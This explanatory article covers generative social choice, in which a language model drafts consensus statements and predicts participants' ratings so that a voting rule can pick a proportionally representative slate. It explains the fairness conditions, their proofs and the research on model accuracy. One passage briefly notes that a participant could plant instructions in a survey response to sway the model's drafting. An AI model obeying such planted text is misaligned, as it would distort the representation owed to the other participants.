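# Generative Social Choice: Combining Language Models with Voting Theory

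## Voting on open-ended questions with the help of language models

Generative social choice is a way of making collective decisions on questions that have no fixed set of answers, such as how society should deal with abortion. Participants describe their views in their own words. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to respond in ordinary language, then drafts short statements that each express a whole viewpoint. It also predicts how well each statement captures each participant's view. A voting rule uses those predictions to assemble a short list of statements, called the slate, which should represent the participants in proportion to how many of them hold each view.

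Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach in *Generative Social Choice*. Six of the seven authors (Sara Fish, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia, Gili Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich) were at Harvard University. Paul Gölz was at a mathematics institute in Berkeley and has since moved to Cornell. The group posted the preprint in September 2023 and revised it that November. A one-page entry by Fish and colleagues (2024) is in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, held in New Haven in July 2024. A further revision, in March 2025, reports a survey on abortion instead of the earlier one on chatbot personalization. The *Journal of the ACM* published the paper in 2026, according to Procaccia's publication list, *Working Papers*.

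### Why voting theory starts from a fixed list

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into a collective decision. One of its central questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, is how a group can choose a winner "from a given set of options". Most of the theory assumes that this set already exists, because voting rules need ballots and people can only rank or approve options that somebody has shown them. Many voting rules are also not well defined when there are infinitely many options, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, and with infinitely many options those points no longer add up to a usable score.

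The drawback of a fixed list of options is that a voting rule can be fair only among those options. Fish and colleagues illustrate this with the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union, which they describe as a choice between the status quo and a clean break. Voters could not choose anything in between, even if an intermediate arrangement would have had much more support than either.

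"Clean break" is the paper's interpretation of the Leave option. The opening section of the Act of Parliament behind the vote, *The referendum*, set the two answers as "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union", and did not specify what kind of exit would follow. Someone who wanted to leave the Union but stay in its single market could tick the same box as someone who wanted no ties at all, and their votes were counted together. The example still holds, because no compromise could win and the ballots did not even record how many people wanted one.

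Longer lists give voters more choice but still limit them to existing proposals. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money, there are thousands or more possible outcomes, but each is an affordable combination of projects already proposed.

### Statements as candidates

Polis, an open-source web application that dates from 2012, makes the list of options less restrictive by letting participants write it. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, participants submit statements of fewer than 140 characters, and the software sends these semi-randomly to other participants, who click agree, disagree or pass. A conversation can grow to hundreds of statements, and nobody has to vote on all of them.

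*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software then looks for structure in the votes. It puts them in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. A standard statistical method reduces the table to a two-dimensional map of opinion, and a clustering algorithm divides the participants into between two and five groups. For every statement, Polis estimates the probability that a member of each group would agree with it, and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is high only when all the groups tend to agree, which gives minorities some protection against being outvoted. Polis's developers wrote in 2021 that its most consequential use in government was in Taiwan, where the vTaiwan platform applied it to the regulation of Uber and Airbnb.

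Officials who receive several hundred statements still need a short list. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, observed that choosing one is like electing a committee, a problem voting theorists already knew. The statements are the candidates, "agree" is a vote of approval, and the short list is the committee. One of Polis's displays lists the statements with the most support among the people who saw them. This is approval voting, which has a known defect. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, the first set can fill the whole list. Polis's clustering is an attempt to deal with this. Halpern and colleagues grant that it has given interesting results, but it comes with no guarantee.

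Committee elections do have a guarantee to offer. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, reasoned that if n voters fill k seats, any n/k of them have a claim to one seat, provided they can agree on somebody to put in it. Justified representation (JR) is the condition that no group of that size, agreed on at least one candidate, ends up with nobody on the committee whom any of its members approves. In symbols, let N be the set of voters, Aᵢ the set of candidates that voter i approves, and W the committee of k members. W satisfies JR if there is no group G ⊆ N for which all three of these hold:

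- |G| ≥ n/k
- some candidate belongs to Aᵢ for every i in G
- Aᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for every i in G

With 100 participants and a list of five statements, justified representation (JR) requires that if 20 or more people all approve the same statement, at least one of them approves something on the list. If the participants split 51 to 49, approval voting gives all five places to the majority. That list violates JR because the other 49 agree with one another and none of them approves anything on it.

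A simple procedure always satisfies the condition. In each round, it picks the statement with the most approvals among the people who remain, then sets aside everyone who approves it. Suppose that after k rounds, a group of n/k people remained who all approved the same statement. That statement had at least n/k supporters in every round, so each statement picked must have had at least as many, and each round set aside at least n/k people. The k rounds would then have set aside all n people, so no such group can remain.

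JR is a weak requirement, though, because one statement that all 49 approve is enough to satisfy it. The other four places can still go to the majority, even though 49 people are more than twice the 20 needed for a claim.

Polis also has to work with missing votes, because most participants vote on only a small share of the statements. In the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 statements and voted on 10.57 of them on average, about 5%. Halpern and colleagues proved that a system which decides in advance which statements to show to whom cannot reliably achieve JR with a practical number of queries. For some list lengths, the number needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. They therefore proposed an adaptive algorithm, which uses the votes so far to decide what to show the next person. This addresses the missing votes, but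 the list still consists only of statements that participants wrote, so a compromise that would have pleased 60 of them cannot appear on it unless a participant thought of it.

### What the language model supplies

Fish and colleagues identify two obstacles between classical social choice and open-ended questions, and argue that language models can get around both.

First, a language model can write a statement that no participant submitted, so in principle the possible outcomes include anything that anyone could say on the subject.

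Generating new statements makes the second obstacle worse, because nobody has voted on a statement that did not exist when the survey closed. Without some way to estimate what people would think of new statements, the process cannot determine which ones are worth writing. The language model therefore uses what each participant wrote about their opinions and values to predict how that person would rate any statement, old or new. Researchers in "virtual democracy" had already trained models on stakeholders' preferences to automate ethical choices in food rescue and kidney exchange, but only over alternatives that had already been specified.

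Using a language model for both jobs is difficult to reconcile with social choice theory, because theorists prove that a rule behaves well on every possible set of ballots, and nobody can prove much about what a language model will output. The framework therefore splits the work into two parts. In the first, the designer treats the model as an oracle that answers certain kinds of question perfectly, and proves that a procedure built on those answers meets a fairness condition. In the second, the designer implements the questions as prompts to a real model and measures how close its answers come to the ideal ones. Designers can use the proofs to decide which questions to test, and the test results to decide which questions a model answers well enough to base further proofs on.

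The formal model has n participants, a finite or infinite universe U of possible statements, and a slate size k. Each participant i has a utility uᵢ(α) for every statement α in U, which measures how well α captures that person's view. In the surveys, this utility is a rating. The procedure is initially given only the list of participants and the slate size. It gets information about statements and utilities through two kinds of query.

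A discriminative query asks for one participant's utility for one statement:

DISC(i, α) = uᵢ(α)

A generative query takes a set S of participants and a number r, and asks for a new text:

GEN(S, r) = the statement α in U that maximizes the r-th highest utility for α among the members of S

Maximizing the r-th highest utility means finding the statement that some group of r people in S can all rate as highly as possible, regardless of how the rest of S rate it. The statement chosen can depend on r. For example, suppose S has four members, utilities range from 0 to 6, and only three statements are possible.

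| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Utilities from highest to lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement α | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6, 1, 0, 0 |
| Statement β | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5, 5, 4, 0 |
| Statement γ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

With r = 1, only the highest rating counts, so the query returns α, which suits Ana perfectly but almost no one else. With r = |S| = 4, the lowest rating counts, so the query returns γ, which is acceptable to everyone but describes no one very well. With r = 2 or r = 3, the query returns β, which three people like and Dev rejects. The useful setting for building a slate is r = n/k, because a group of that size has a claim to its own statement.

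The definition implicitly assumes that ratings are comparable across people. The r-th highest utility comes from ranking different people's ratings together, so a 5 from Ana has to mean roughly what a 5 from Ben means. This assumption is stronger for a seven-point scale than for approval votes.

### How far "future-proof" goes

Fish and colleagues call theorems of this kind "future-proof". They argue that as language models keep improving, the models will answer the queries more reliably, and the procedures will get better without anyone having to redo the mathematics.

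This is right as a claim about the proofs. The theorem that exact answers lead to a fair slate does not depend on any particular model, so a new model cannot make it obsolete. One practical limit has already disappeared. In an early version, the authors had to condense each participant's answers so that those of 100 people would fit into the 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that an older GPT-4 could process at once. GPT-4o, which they used later, can process 128,000.

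But the theorem assumes exact answers, and a real model will not find the single best statement among all possible ones. The proof alone does not show whether any guarantee holds when the answers are merely good. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved guarantees that hold when the answers to the queries are only approximately right.

A model's answers may also be poor in any particular use. Models can be biased against groups of people or points of view, and a participant might plant instructions in a survey response to sway the drafting. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on the finished slate alongside statements written by other participants. The slate would stand only if there were no large enough coalition whose members would jointly prefer one of those rival statements. This check works even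 if the model's output is arbitrarily bad, but it covers only rival statements that somebody wrote down, and the reason for using a model was to find statements that nobody had written.

The accuracy of the language model has no bearing on whether the fairness condition is the right one, since even a perfect oracle could be used to satisfy a poor condition. Fish and colleagues accept a version of this point when they separate two doubts about AI in public participation: whether the AI components can be trusted, and whether the process around them is democratic. Better models help only with the first doubt.

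Chooi and colleagues, who include Gölz and Procaccia from the original paper, have since used a different condition. They want one statement of common ground instead of a slate, so they use the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Roughly, a group of 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. Their generative query also differs, because it draws a statement at random from a fixed source, such as a model's responses to one prompt, instead of searching for the best one. They chose the condition because of the outcome they wanted, and a more capable model would not have removed the need for that choice. For slates, Fish and colleagues chose balanced justified representation, a stronger form of JR, and the case for it has to rest on what it means for a few statements to represent many people.

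## When a set of statements represents a population fairly

### Equal shares

Fish and colleagues say justified representation (JR) is weak because a single statement can count as representing any number of people. Balanced justified representation (BJR) therefore requires a balanced matching, which assigns each participant to one statement on the slate and gives every statement the same number of participants, n/k, up to rounding.

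Write ω(i) for participant i's matched statement. A slate W satisfies BJR if there is a balanced matching ω: N → W for which no coalition S, statement α and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

Here α can be any possible statement, even one nobody has written. Equivalently, the condition requires that, for every statement and every rating level, fewer than n/k people rate that statement at or above that level while rating their matched statement below it.

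If the 100 participants split 51 to 49 over a list of five statements, and each side agrees on at least one statement, BJR guarantees the minority at least two places on the list, while JR guarantees it one. Under BJR, at most 19 of the 49 can be matched to a statement they do not approve. The other 30 or more must be matched to statements they do approve, and because each statement has room for only 20 people, they need at least two.

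The political scientist B. L. Monroe proposed equal shares of this kind in 1995. According to *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016), Monroe's rule finds the best balanced allocation of voters for every possible committee, then selects the committee whose allocation gives the highest total satisfaction. BJR uses the same kind of allocation, but it only rules out slates to which a large enough group could jointly object, rather than maximizing total satisfaction.

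### Why Fish and colleagues wanted a new condition

Voting theorists already had several conditions stronger than JR. Fish and colleagues use two small examples to explain why they did not adopt one of them. In the first, three people need a slate of three statements, and a 1 means the person approves the statement.

| | X | X′ | Y | Y′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
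| Person 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slate {X, Y, Y′} satisfies JR because everyone approves at least one of its statements. Yet two thirds of the people get only one third of the statements. The slate fails BJR because each statement can be assigned to only one person, so either person 1 or person 2 is assigned Y or Y′. Since n/k = 1, that person alone is a large enough coalition to object.

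Extended justified representation (EJR) also excludes this slate, but for a different reason. It measures a person's satisfaction as the sum of their ratings for everything on the slate. A group of at least ℓ·n/k people can claim ℓ statements. The claim is worth the sum of the lowest ratings that any group member gives to each of those statements, and at least one member must get a total no lower than this from the actual slate. Persons 1 and 2 are enough people to claim both X and X′, which would give each of them a total of 2, but {X, Y, Y′} gives each of them only 1.

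Adding up ratings causes problems when some statements are more specific than others. In the next example, two people need a slate of two statements.

| | X₁ | X₂ | Y | Y′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

X₁ and X₂ each describe one person's view closely, while Y and Y′ are vaguer statements that both people find tolerable. Each person's ratings add up to 3 for the slate {X₁, X₂} and 4 for {Y, Y′}, so EJR excludes {X₁, X₂}. But {X₁, X₂} is the only slate that satisfies BJR. On any other slate, at least one person is matched to a statement they rate 2 or lower and could object by pointing to one they rate 3.

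Fish and colleagues think {X₁, X₂} is the better slate because it represents each person as specifically as possible. That is a judgment about what a slate is for, but BJR also has a technical advantage. If the 3s in the table became 5s, with the order of the ratings unchanged, {X₁, X₂} would satisfy EJR. The result under BJR would stay the same, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. This matters for survey ratings because nobody knows whether the step from "excellently" to "exceptionally" is as large as the step below it.

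The September 2023 version of the paper aimed for EJR. On a question about climate change, the process returned three nearly identical statements, each calling for systemic change and new technology. Adding up ratings encourages this repetition, because a person who likes one statement will rate each near-copy almost as highly.

### What the balanced matching costs

BJR implies JR, but Fish and colleagues prove that it neither implies nor follows from the stronger conditions in the literature. One of these is proportional justified representation (PJR). Under PJR, if at least ℓ·n/k people all approve the same ℓ statements, the slate must contain at least ℓ statements that somebody in the group approves. Their counterexample satisfies BJR but not PJR. Four statements must represent six people, so a group needs at least 1.5 people for each statement it claims. Three people approve the same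 two statements, so PJR requires the slate to contain at least two statements that somebody among them approves. It contains only one, and only two of the three approve it. BJR still holds because the third person alone falls short of the 1.5 people needed to claim a statement.

This failure comes from rounding. If k divides n, BJR implies PJR. In a group of ℓ·n/k people who agree on a statement, fewer than n/k can be matched to a statement they do not approve, so more than (ℓ − 1)·n/k are matched to one they do approve. Each place on the slate is matched to n/k people, so these members are spread across at least ℓ places. The same counting shows that, when k divides n, BJR also implies reward PJR+, a newer condition from *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026). In that paper, simulations of a population's members each write a response, and a rule selects k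 of the responses. If every member of a group of ℓ·n/k people gives the same unselected response a score of at least t, reward PJR+ requires at least ℓ selected responses that each score t or higher with some member of the group.

Conversely, BJR can exclude a slate on which everyone approves at least one statement. Suppose eight people need four statements. Persons 1 to 4 approve X and persons 5 to 8 approve Y. Person 1 also approves X′, person 5 also approves Y′, and for every pair of people there is a statement that only those two approve. The slate {X, X′, Y, Y′} satisfies EJR but fails BJR. BJR requires each statement to be assigned to two people, but only person 1 approves X′ and only person 5 approves Y′. At least one person assigned to X′ and one assigned to Y′ therefore don't approve their statement, and these two can object because there is another statement that they both approve.

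In this case, a slate with two copies of X and two of Y satisfies BJR. Fish and colleagues allow such repetition and consider it suitable when several segments of the population have identical preferences. A second copy of X gives the reader no new view, but it shows that the view has more support. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) objects that neither JR nor BJR explicitly accounts for diversity. It proposes a variant, DiverseBJR, that keeps the balance requirement and also promotes variety among the selected opinions.

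Without the common threshold θ, a coalition could object whenever all its members prefer α to their matched statements, and some populations would have no slate that satisfies this simpler rule. Suppose six people form two trios, and each trio rates three statements of its own as below and gives 0 to the other trio's statements.

| | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
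| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With three places on the slate, one of the trios gets at most one statement. If that statement is D, persons 2 and 3 both prefer E, and two people are enough to object. The ratings are symmetrical, so choosing E or F would also leave two people who prefer another statement. Under BJR, persons 2 and 3 have no valid objection as long as person 2 is matched to D. Person 3 rates E at 1, so θ can be at most 1, and person 2 already rates D at 1.

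### A procedure that always satisfies BJR

Fish and colleagues' Process 1 builds a slate of k statements for n participants, adding one statement per round. Each round starts with a generative query for the statement that maximizes the (n/k)-th highest rating among the remaining participants. The process adds that statement to the slate, uses discriminative queries to find the n/k remaining participants who rate it highest, matches them to it and removes them. With 100 participants and five statements, this takes five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones.

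Suppose six people need two statements, so that n/k = 3, and only three statements are possible.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| Statement B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Statement C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 19 |

The third-highest rating is 5 for A and 4 for both B and C, so the process picks A and removes persons 1 to 3. Among persons 4 to 6, the third-highest rating is 0 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, so the process picks B. Everyone now has a matched statement they rate 4 or higher.

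A rule that picked the two statements with the highest totals would have chosen A and C instead. That slate fails BJR because persons 4 to 6 all rate B at 4 or more and both A and C below 4.

Process 1 always satisfies BJR. Suppose a group of at least n/k people all rate some statement α at θ or higher. The process eventually removes everyone, so there is a first round in which it removes a member of this group. At the start of that round the whole group is still present, so α's (n/k)-th highest rating among the people remaining is at least θ. The query returns the statement with the best (n/k)-th highest rating, so at least n/k people rate that statement at θ or higher too. The group member removed is among its n/k strongest supporters and therefore also rates it at θ or higher. Since this person's matched statement reaches the threshold, the group has no valid objection.

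The argument never uses a list of candidates. It covers every possible statement, provided that the generative query really does search all of them.

### When a query can cover only some of the participants

Process 1 begins with a generative query about all n participants, so the prompt has to contain everyone's views. A language model can only process a limited amount of text at once, which raises the question of whether smaller queries would be enough.

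Fish and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee even JR, however many queries it makes, if each query covers at most (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people, which is slightly fewer than n/k. With 100 participants and five statements, that limit is 16 people. Suppose all 100 approve one popular statement and, for every set of 16 people, there is a niche statement that only those 16 approve. When a query covers any set of 16, the niche statement is a correct answer because all 16 approve it. Five niche statements satisfy at most 80 people. The other 20 approve nothing on the slate, though they all approve the popular statement, which no query returned.

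Queries that cover n/k people are enough in principle, because the process can try every group of that size, but with 100 participants there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20.

Even when queries are large enough to cover n/8 people each, a process still needs at least (2/k)·e^(n/(12k)) generative queries to guarantee JR. For 2,400 participants and ten statements, that is about 97 million queries, although each can cover 300 people and a group needs only 240 members to claim a statement.

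The proof makes the popular statements harder to find. In this case it would divide the 2,400 people at random into five camps of about 480, each with a statement that the whole camp approves. Every set of 120 people also has its own niche statement. A query about 300 people includes about 60 from each camp, so a niche statement that suits 120 of the 300 has more support among them than any camp's statement. Ten niche statements satisfy at most 1,200 people. That leaves at least 1,200 people from the five camps, so at least one camp has 240 or more people who approve none of the ten statements.

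Real opinions are unlikely to look like this, because that would require an enormous number of statements that each appeal to an arbitrary set of people and to nobody else. Fish and colleagues use the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity in learning theory, to measure how far a population is from that extreme. Here it is the size, d, of the largest group of possible participants in which every subset can be separated from the rest by some statement and threshold, meaning that everyone in the subset rates the statement at or above the threshold and everyone else in the group rates it below. If opinions lie on a line and people prefer statements close to their own position, d is 2. Every subset of a group of two can be separated, but in a group of three, no statement appeals to the two people at the ends and not to the one in the middle. If opinions vary along three dimensions, such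 as social, fiscal and religious attitudes, d is 4.

When d is finite, a random sample can stand in for the whole population in the generative query. In each round, the modified process samples participants, keeps those it has not yet removed and asks for a statement on the basis of their views alone. It still needs discriminative queries for everyone who remains, to decide whom the statement represents. The sample size is of order

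k⁴(d + log(k/p)),

where p is the probability that the resulting slate fails BJR. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so a country needs no larger a sample than a city.

The fourth power of k comes from the precision the proof requires. The share of people in the sample who would support a statement must be within 1/(4k²) of the share among all participants, which is one percentage point when k = 5. The sample size grows with the inverse square of that margin. For k = 5, d = 4 and p = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 12,000 people, multiplied by a constant that Fish and colleagues do not state. Their detailed version of the process includes a factor of 16 and another unspecified constant. It uses everyone if the population is no more than twice the sample size, so the theorem helps only with large populations. Even with 12,000 people, a prompt of 128,000 tokens would have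 room for only about ten tokens per person.

The value of d is also an assumption. Fish and colleagues give a rough upper limit of about 20 per word in a statement, which requires no theory of how opinions vary. For 50-word statements, d could be as high as 1,000, and the formula would give more than 600,000 people before any constant is applied.

### Statements of different lengths

Process 1 controls the number of statements but not how long they are. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia replaced the fixed number k with a limit on total words. Write L for the limit and c(α) for the length of statement α. Each participant then has a claim to L/n words, and a coalition can object with α only if its members' combined words would pay for it:

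|S| ≥ ⌈c(α)·n/L⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The matching changes in the same way, so that a statement twice as long represents twice as many people. The other two conditions stay the same. The result is called cost-balanced justified representation (cBJR).

Suppose nine people hold one opinion, one person holds the opposite, and a slate can have at most 100 words. One with ten words for each side gives everyone a statement they like, but a reader would think the population was evenly divided. cBJR requires 90 words for the nine people's opinion, in one statement or several.

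Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also show that cBJR implies a version of EJR if joining two statements always produces one that each person rates at least as high as the sum of their ratings for the two. They consider this assumption natural if ratings are additive. But under it, the preference for specific statements disappears. In the example with two people, joining Y and Y′ would give a double-length statement that both people rate at 4, and they could use it to object to {X₁, X₂}. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with a rating scale that has a maximum, since two statements rated 4 out of 6 cannot combine into one rated 8.

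### Guarantees for imperfect answers

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia use a different generative query from the original one. It specifies a rating level ℓ and a maximum length x, and asks for the statement within that length that the most people rate at ℓ or higher. Four numbers describe how far the model's answers can fall short:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating, for any participant and any statement.
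- γ is the fraction of the best possible number of supporters that the generated statement is sure to reach.
- δ is the number of rating points by which those supporters may fall short of ℓ.
- μ is the fraction of the permitted length within which the model effectively searches. GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed, so the generated statement has to compete only with statements of up to about μx words.

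Perfect answers have β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

The new process starts at the highest rating level and looks for a statement with at least as many supporters at that level as its length requires. If it finds one, it adds the statement and removes that many supporters; otherwise, it moves down a level. If the predicted ratings are exact and γ is the only error, one generative query for each combination of level and length is enough. With other errors, this fast version can fail badly. For instance, the model might write a statement that its supporters rate exactly at ℓ, but the discriminative query might predict ratings just below ℓ for all of them, and the process would discard a good statement. A slower version also generates statements for every level above ℓ and tries every possible length.

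The slower version satisfies an approximate form of cBJR, in which a coalition has a valid objection only if it is larger than usual by a factor of 1/(γμ) and every member's matched statement falls more than 2β + δ points below θ. The rating error β counts twice because the process may rate a statement the coalition likes β points too low and rate the statement it eventually gives a member β points too high.

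Suppose β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9. The slack in ratings is 2 + 1 = 3 points, and coalitions have to be 1/0.72 ≈ 1.39 times as large. With 100 participants and a statement that takes up a fifth of the words, an objection needs 28 people instead of 20. On a scale from 1 to 6, 28 people who would all rate the missing statement 6 can object only if each of them rates their matched statement 1 or 2. If they would all rate the missing statement 4, they cannot object, because no rating on the scale is more than three points below 4.

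No procedure could do much better with the same queries. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia prove that no algorithm can guarantee a rating slack below 2β + δ, or a coalition-size factor below 1/(μ(γ + 1/m)), where m is the number of statements on the slate. With the values above, the second bound is 1.11 for five statements and 1.31 for 20, and it approaches 1.39 as the slate grows.

The theorem is hard to apply to a real model because β measures the worst prediction error, not the average. If a model's predictions are usually within half a point but off by three points for one person, β is 3. The slack is then at least 6 points, which exceeds the range of a scale from 1 to 6, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A low average error in a test therefore cannot show that the guarantee holds.

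Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia used a simulation with 60 artificial participants to test whether typical errors do less damage than the worst case. Each statement took positions on some of five issues, and its length was the number of issues it covered. The computer could work out the perfect answers, so the researchers could add errors of a chosen size. Over 100 simulated populations, the violations were on average well within what the theorem allows, but errors often led to violations of exact cBJR. With perfect answers, the slower version never violated it. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, it violated exact cBJR in 45 of the 100 populations, even though ratings could range over 20 points. With β = δ = 2 and γ = μ = 0.7, it did so in all of them.

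## How well language models answer for participants

### Predicting one person's rating

The procedures described so far need a model that can predict how a given person would rate a statement and write a statement that a given group would rate highly. Fish and colleagues tested both abilities with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They used data from a survey about abortion in which 100 US residents answered four open questions, summed up their position in three sentences, then rated five example statements and explained each rating. Participants rated how well each statement captured their view on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). They wrote between 124 and 1,324 words each and took a median of 26 minutes.

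For a discriminative query, "Generative Social Choice" instructs GPT-4o to act as a text-completion tool that guesses a user's next survey answer. The prompt contains the person's free-text answers, followed by the example statements with that person's ratings and explanations, and then the new statement. The free text gives the model the person's views, and the ratings show how generously they use the scale.

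GPT-4o answers with a single digit, but it first computes a probability for each possible digit. The prediction is the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the model gives one participant a 20% chance of answering 3, 50% of answering 4 and 30% of answering 5, and gives another participant 30%, 50% and 20%. The most likely answer is 4 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.1 and 3.9. Process 1 must find the 20 people who rate a statement highest, and whole-number predictions would produce many ties.

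To measure accuracy, Fish and colleagues hid one of a participant's five ratings at a time and had GPT-4o predict it from everything else, which gave 500 predictions. These were off by 0.93 points on average. Process 1 uses only the order of the predictions, so their order matters more than their size. Among pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed, GPT-4o ordered 86.7% correctly, counting ties as half correct, compared with 50% for guessing. It rarely got the order wrong when the true ratings were more than one step apart.

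A model could do fairly well on this test just by knowing which statements are popular, but GPT-4o still got 83.3% of pairs right when both predictions were about the same statement. It got 87.4% right when both were about the same participant. The 83.3% figure is the most relevant to deciding whom a statement represents, because that decision compares different people's ratings of one statement.

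The test was easier than it looks because two of the five examples were pro-choice statements whose ratings had a correlation of 0.88. When GPT-4o predicted a person's rating of one, the prompt included that person's rating of the other. Simply copying the person's rating of the most similar statement might have done well too, but Fish and colleagues compared GPT-4o only with a constant guess.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, ran a similar comparison with newer models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna. The models filled in missing answers to two questionnaires, one about automated cars and one about light electric vehicles, after seeing about 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers. The simple baseline chose whichever answer was closest in wording to something the person had already said. The models always beat it on automated cars, but on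 light electric vehicles they did no better than the baseline when they had seen only 20% of the answers. The data for that questionnaire are not public and the topic is less studied, so the models had less relevant training data. GPT-4o's accuracy on abortion, one of the most heavily polled topics in the United States, may not carry over to topics such as a local planning dispute.

### Evidence from larger studies

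Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) provide the best current evidence on predicting individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They have since redone their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. Given both the interviews and the surveys, the model matched 72.8% of a person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. It matched 60.4% from demographic details alone, and always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time. The model therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the 59.3% from the most common answer and the 79.5% from participants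 themselves.

That retest figure also fits poorly with the theory's assumption that each person's utility for a statement is a fixed number. Some of GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 probably comes from people whose own ratings would have changed by the following week.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation across people between predicted and real answers, calculated for each outcome, averaged only 0.20. On a measure of closeness where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 when the model had only demographic details and 0.734 when it had no personal information. GPT-4o's error on the abortion statements converts to a score of about 0.85 on the same measure.

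The most likely reason for the difference is the information the models were given about participants. The 500 questions were mostly about personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, while the new studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation. Fish and colleagues' participants had written at length about the same question on which the model had to predict their ratings. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports figures closer to theirs. For each of two recommendations, predicted support agreed with participants' earlier votes for or against 81% of the time, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.61.

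Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, simulated 500 members of a German household panel and reached 78.8% accuracy at best on 183 held-out questions. A raw record of each person's past answers worked better than a narrative summary, which supports giving the discriminative query people's own words.

Language models predict some participants' answers less accurately than others'. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a Dutch panel. Given people's background details and relevant past answers, the models matched 51% to 54% of their answers to the panel's core questions. With no personal information, GPT 5.4 matched 48%. The models did worst on subjective questions and on people with rare patterns of answers. This is a problem for a method meant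 to protect minorities, because models may be worst at predicting the ratings of the people who most need a guarantee. The choice of model made less difference than the kind of question and respondent, so a newer model may not solve this problem.

Mistakes about individuals can partly cancel out in a collective decision. *Generative AI voting* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 50,000 model-driven voters in 363 real elections. The models' choices often differed from people's on complex ballots and less so on simple ones, but proportional voting rules made the outcomes less sensitive to those differences. The simulated voters chose only among existing options, though, not newly written statements.

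### Writing a statement for a group

Fish and colleagues first tried to answer generative queries with a single prompt. GPT-4o summarized each participant's free text, and the prompt included all the summaries. The statements GPT-4o then wrote did not change enough with the group size r.

The query combines two jobs, which are choosing r people who could agree and writing something for them to agree on. GPT-4o was good at the writing but struggled to choose the people, even when the researchers had it work through the two jobs in order. They therefore left the choice to a clustering algorithm:

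1. GPT-4o rates how well each of 50 points, drawn at random from the summaries, fits each participant. The 50 ratings place every participant in a 50-dimensional space, where people with similar opinions are close together.
2. One algorithm divides the remaining participants into groups of n/k. Another picks a few people at random and gathers their nearest neighbors into groups of five or ten, which should agree more closely and so allow more specific statements.
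3. For each group, GPT-4o lists the shared views and the disagreements, decides what to include, and writes a first-person statement aimed at the least satisfied member.
4. Discriminative queries score every new statement, along with unused ones from earlier rounds, and the process keeps the statement with the highest (n/k)-th predicted rating.

The researchers compared generated statements with participants' own in 1,000 random groups of four. Each statement's score was the lowest rating that anyone in the group was predicted to give it. A single generated statement scored higher than all four participants' statements 61.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than theirs. The best of four generated statements did so 79.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50%, since half of the eight statements were generated.

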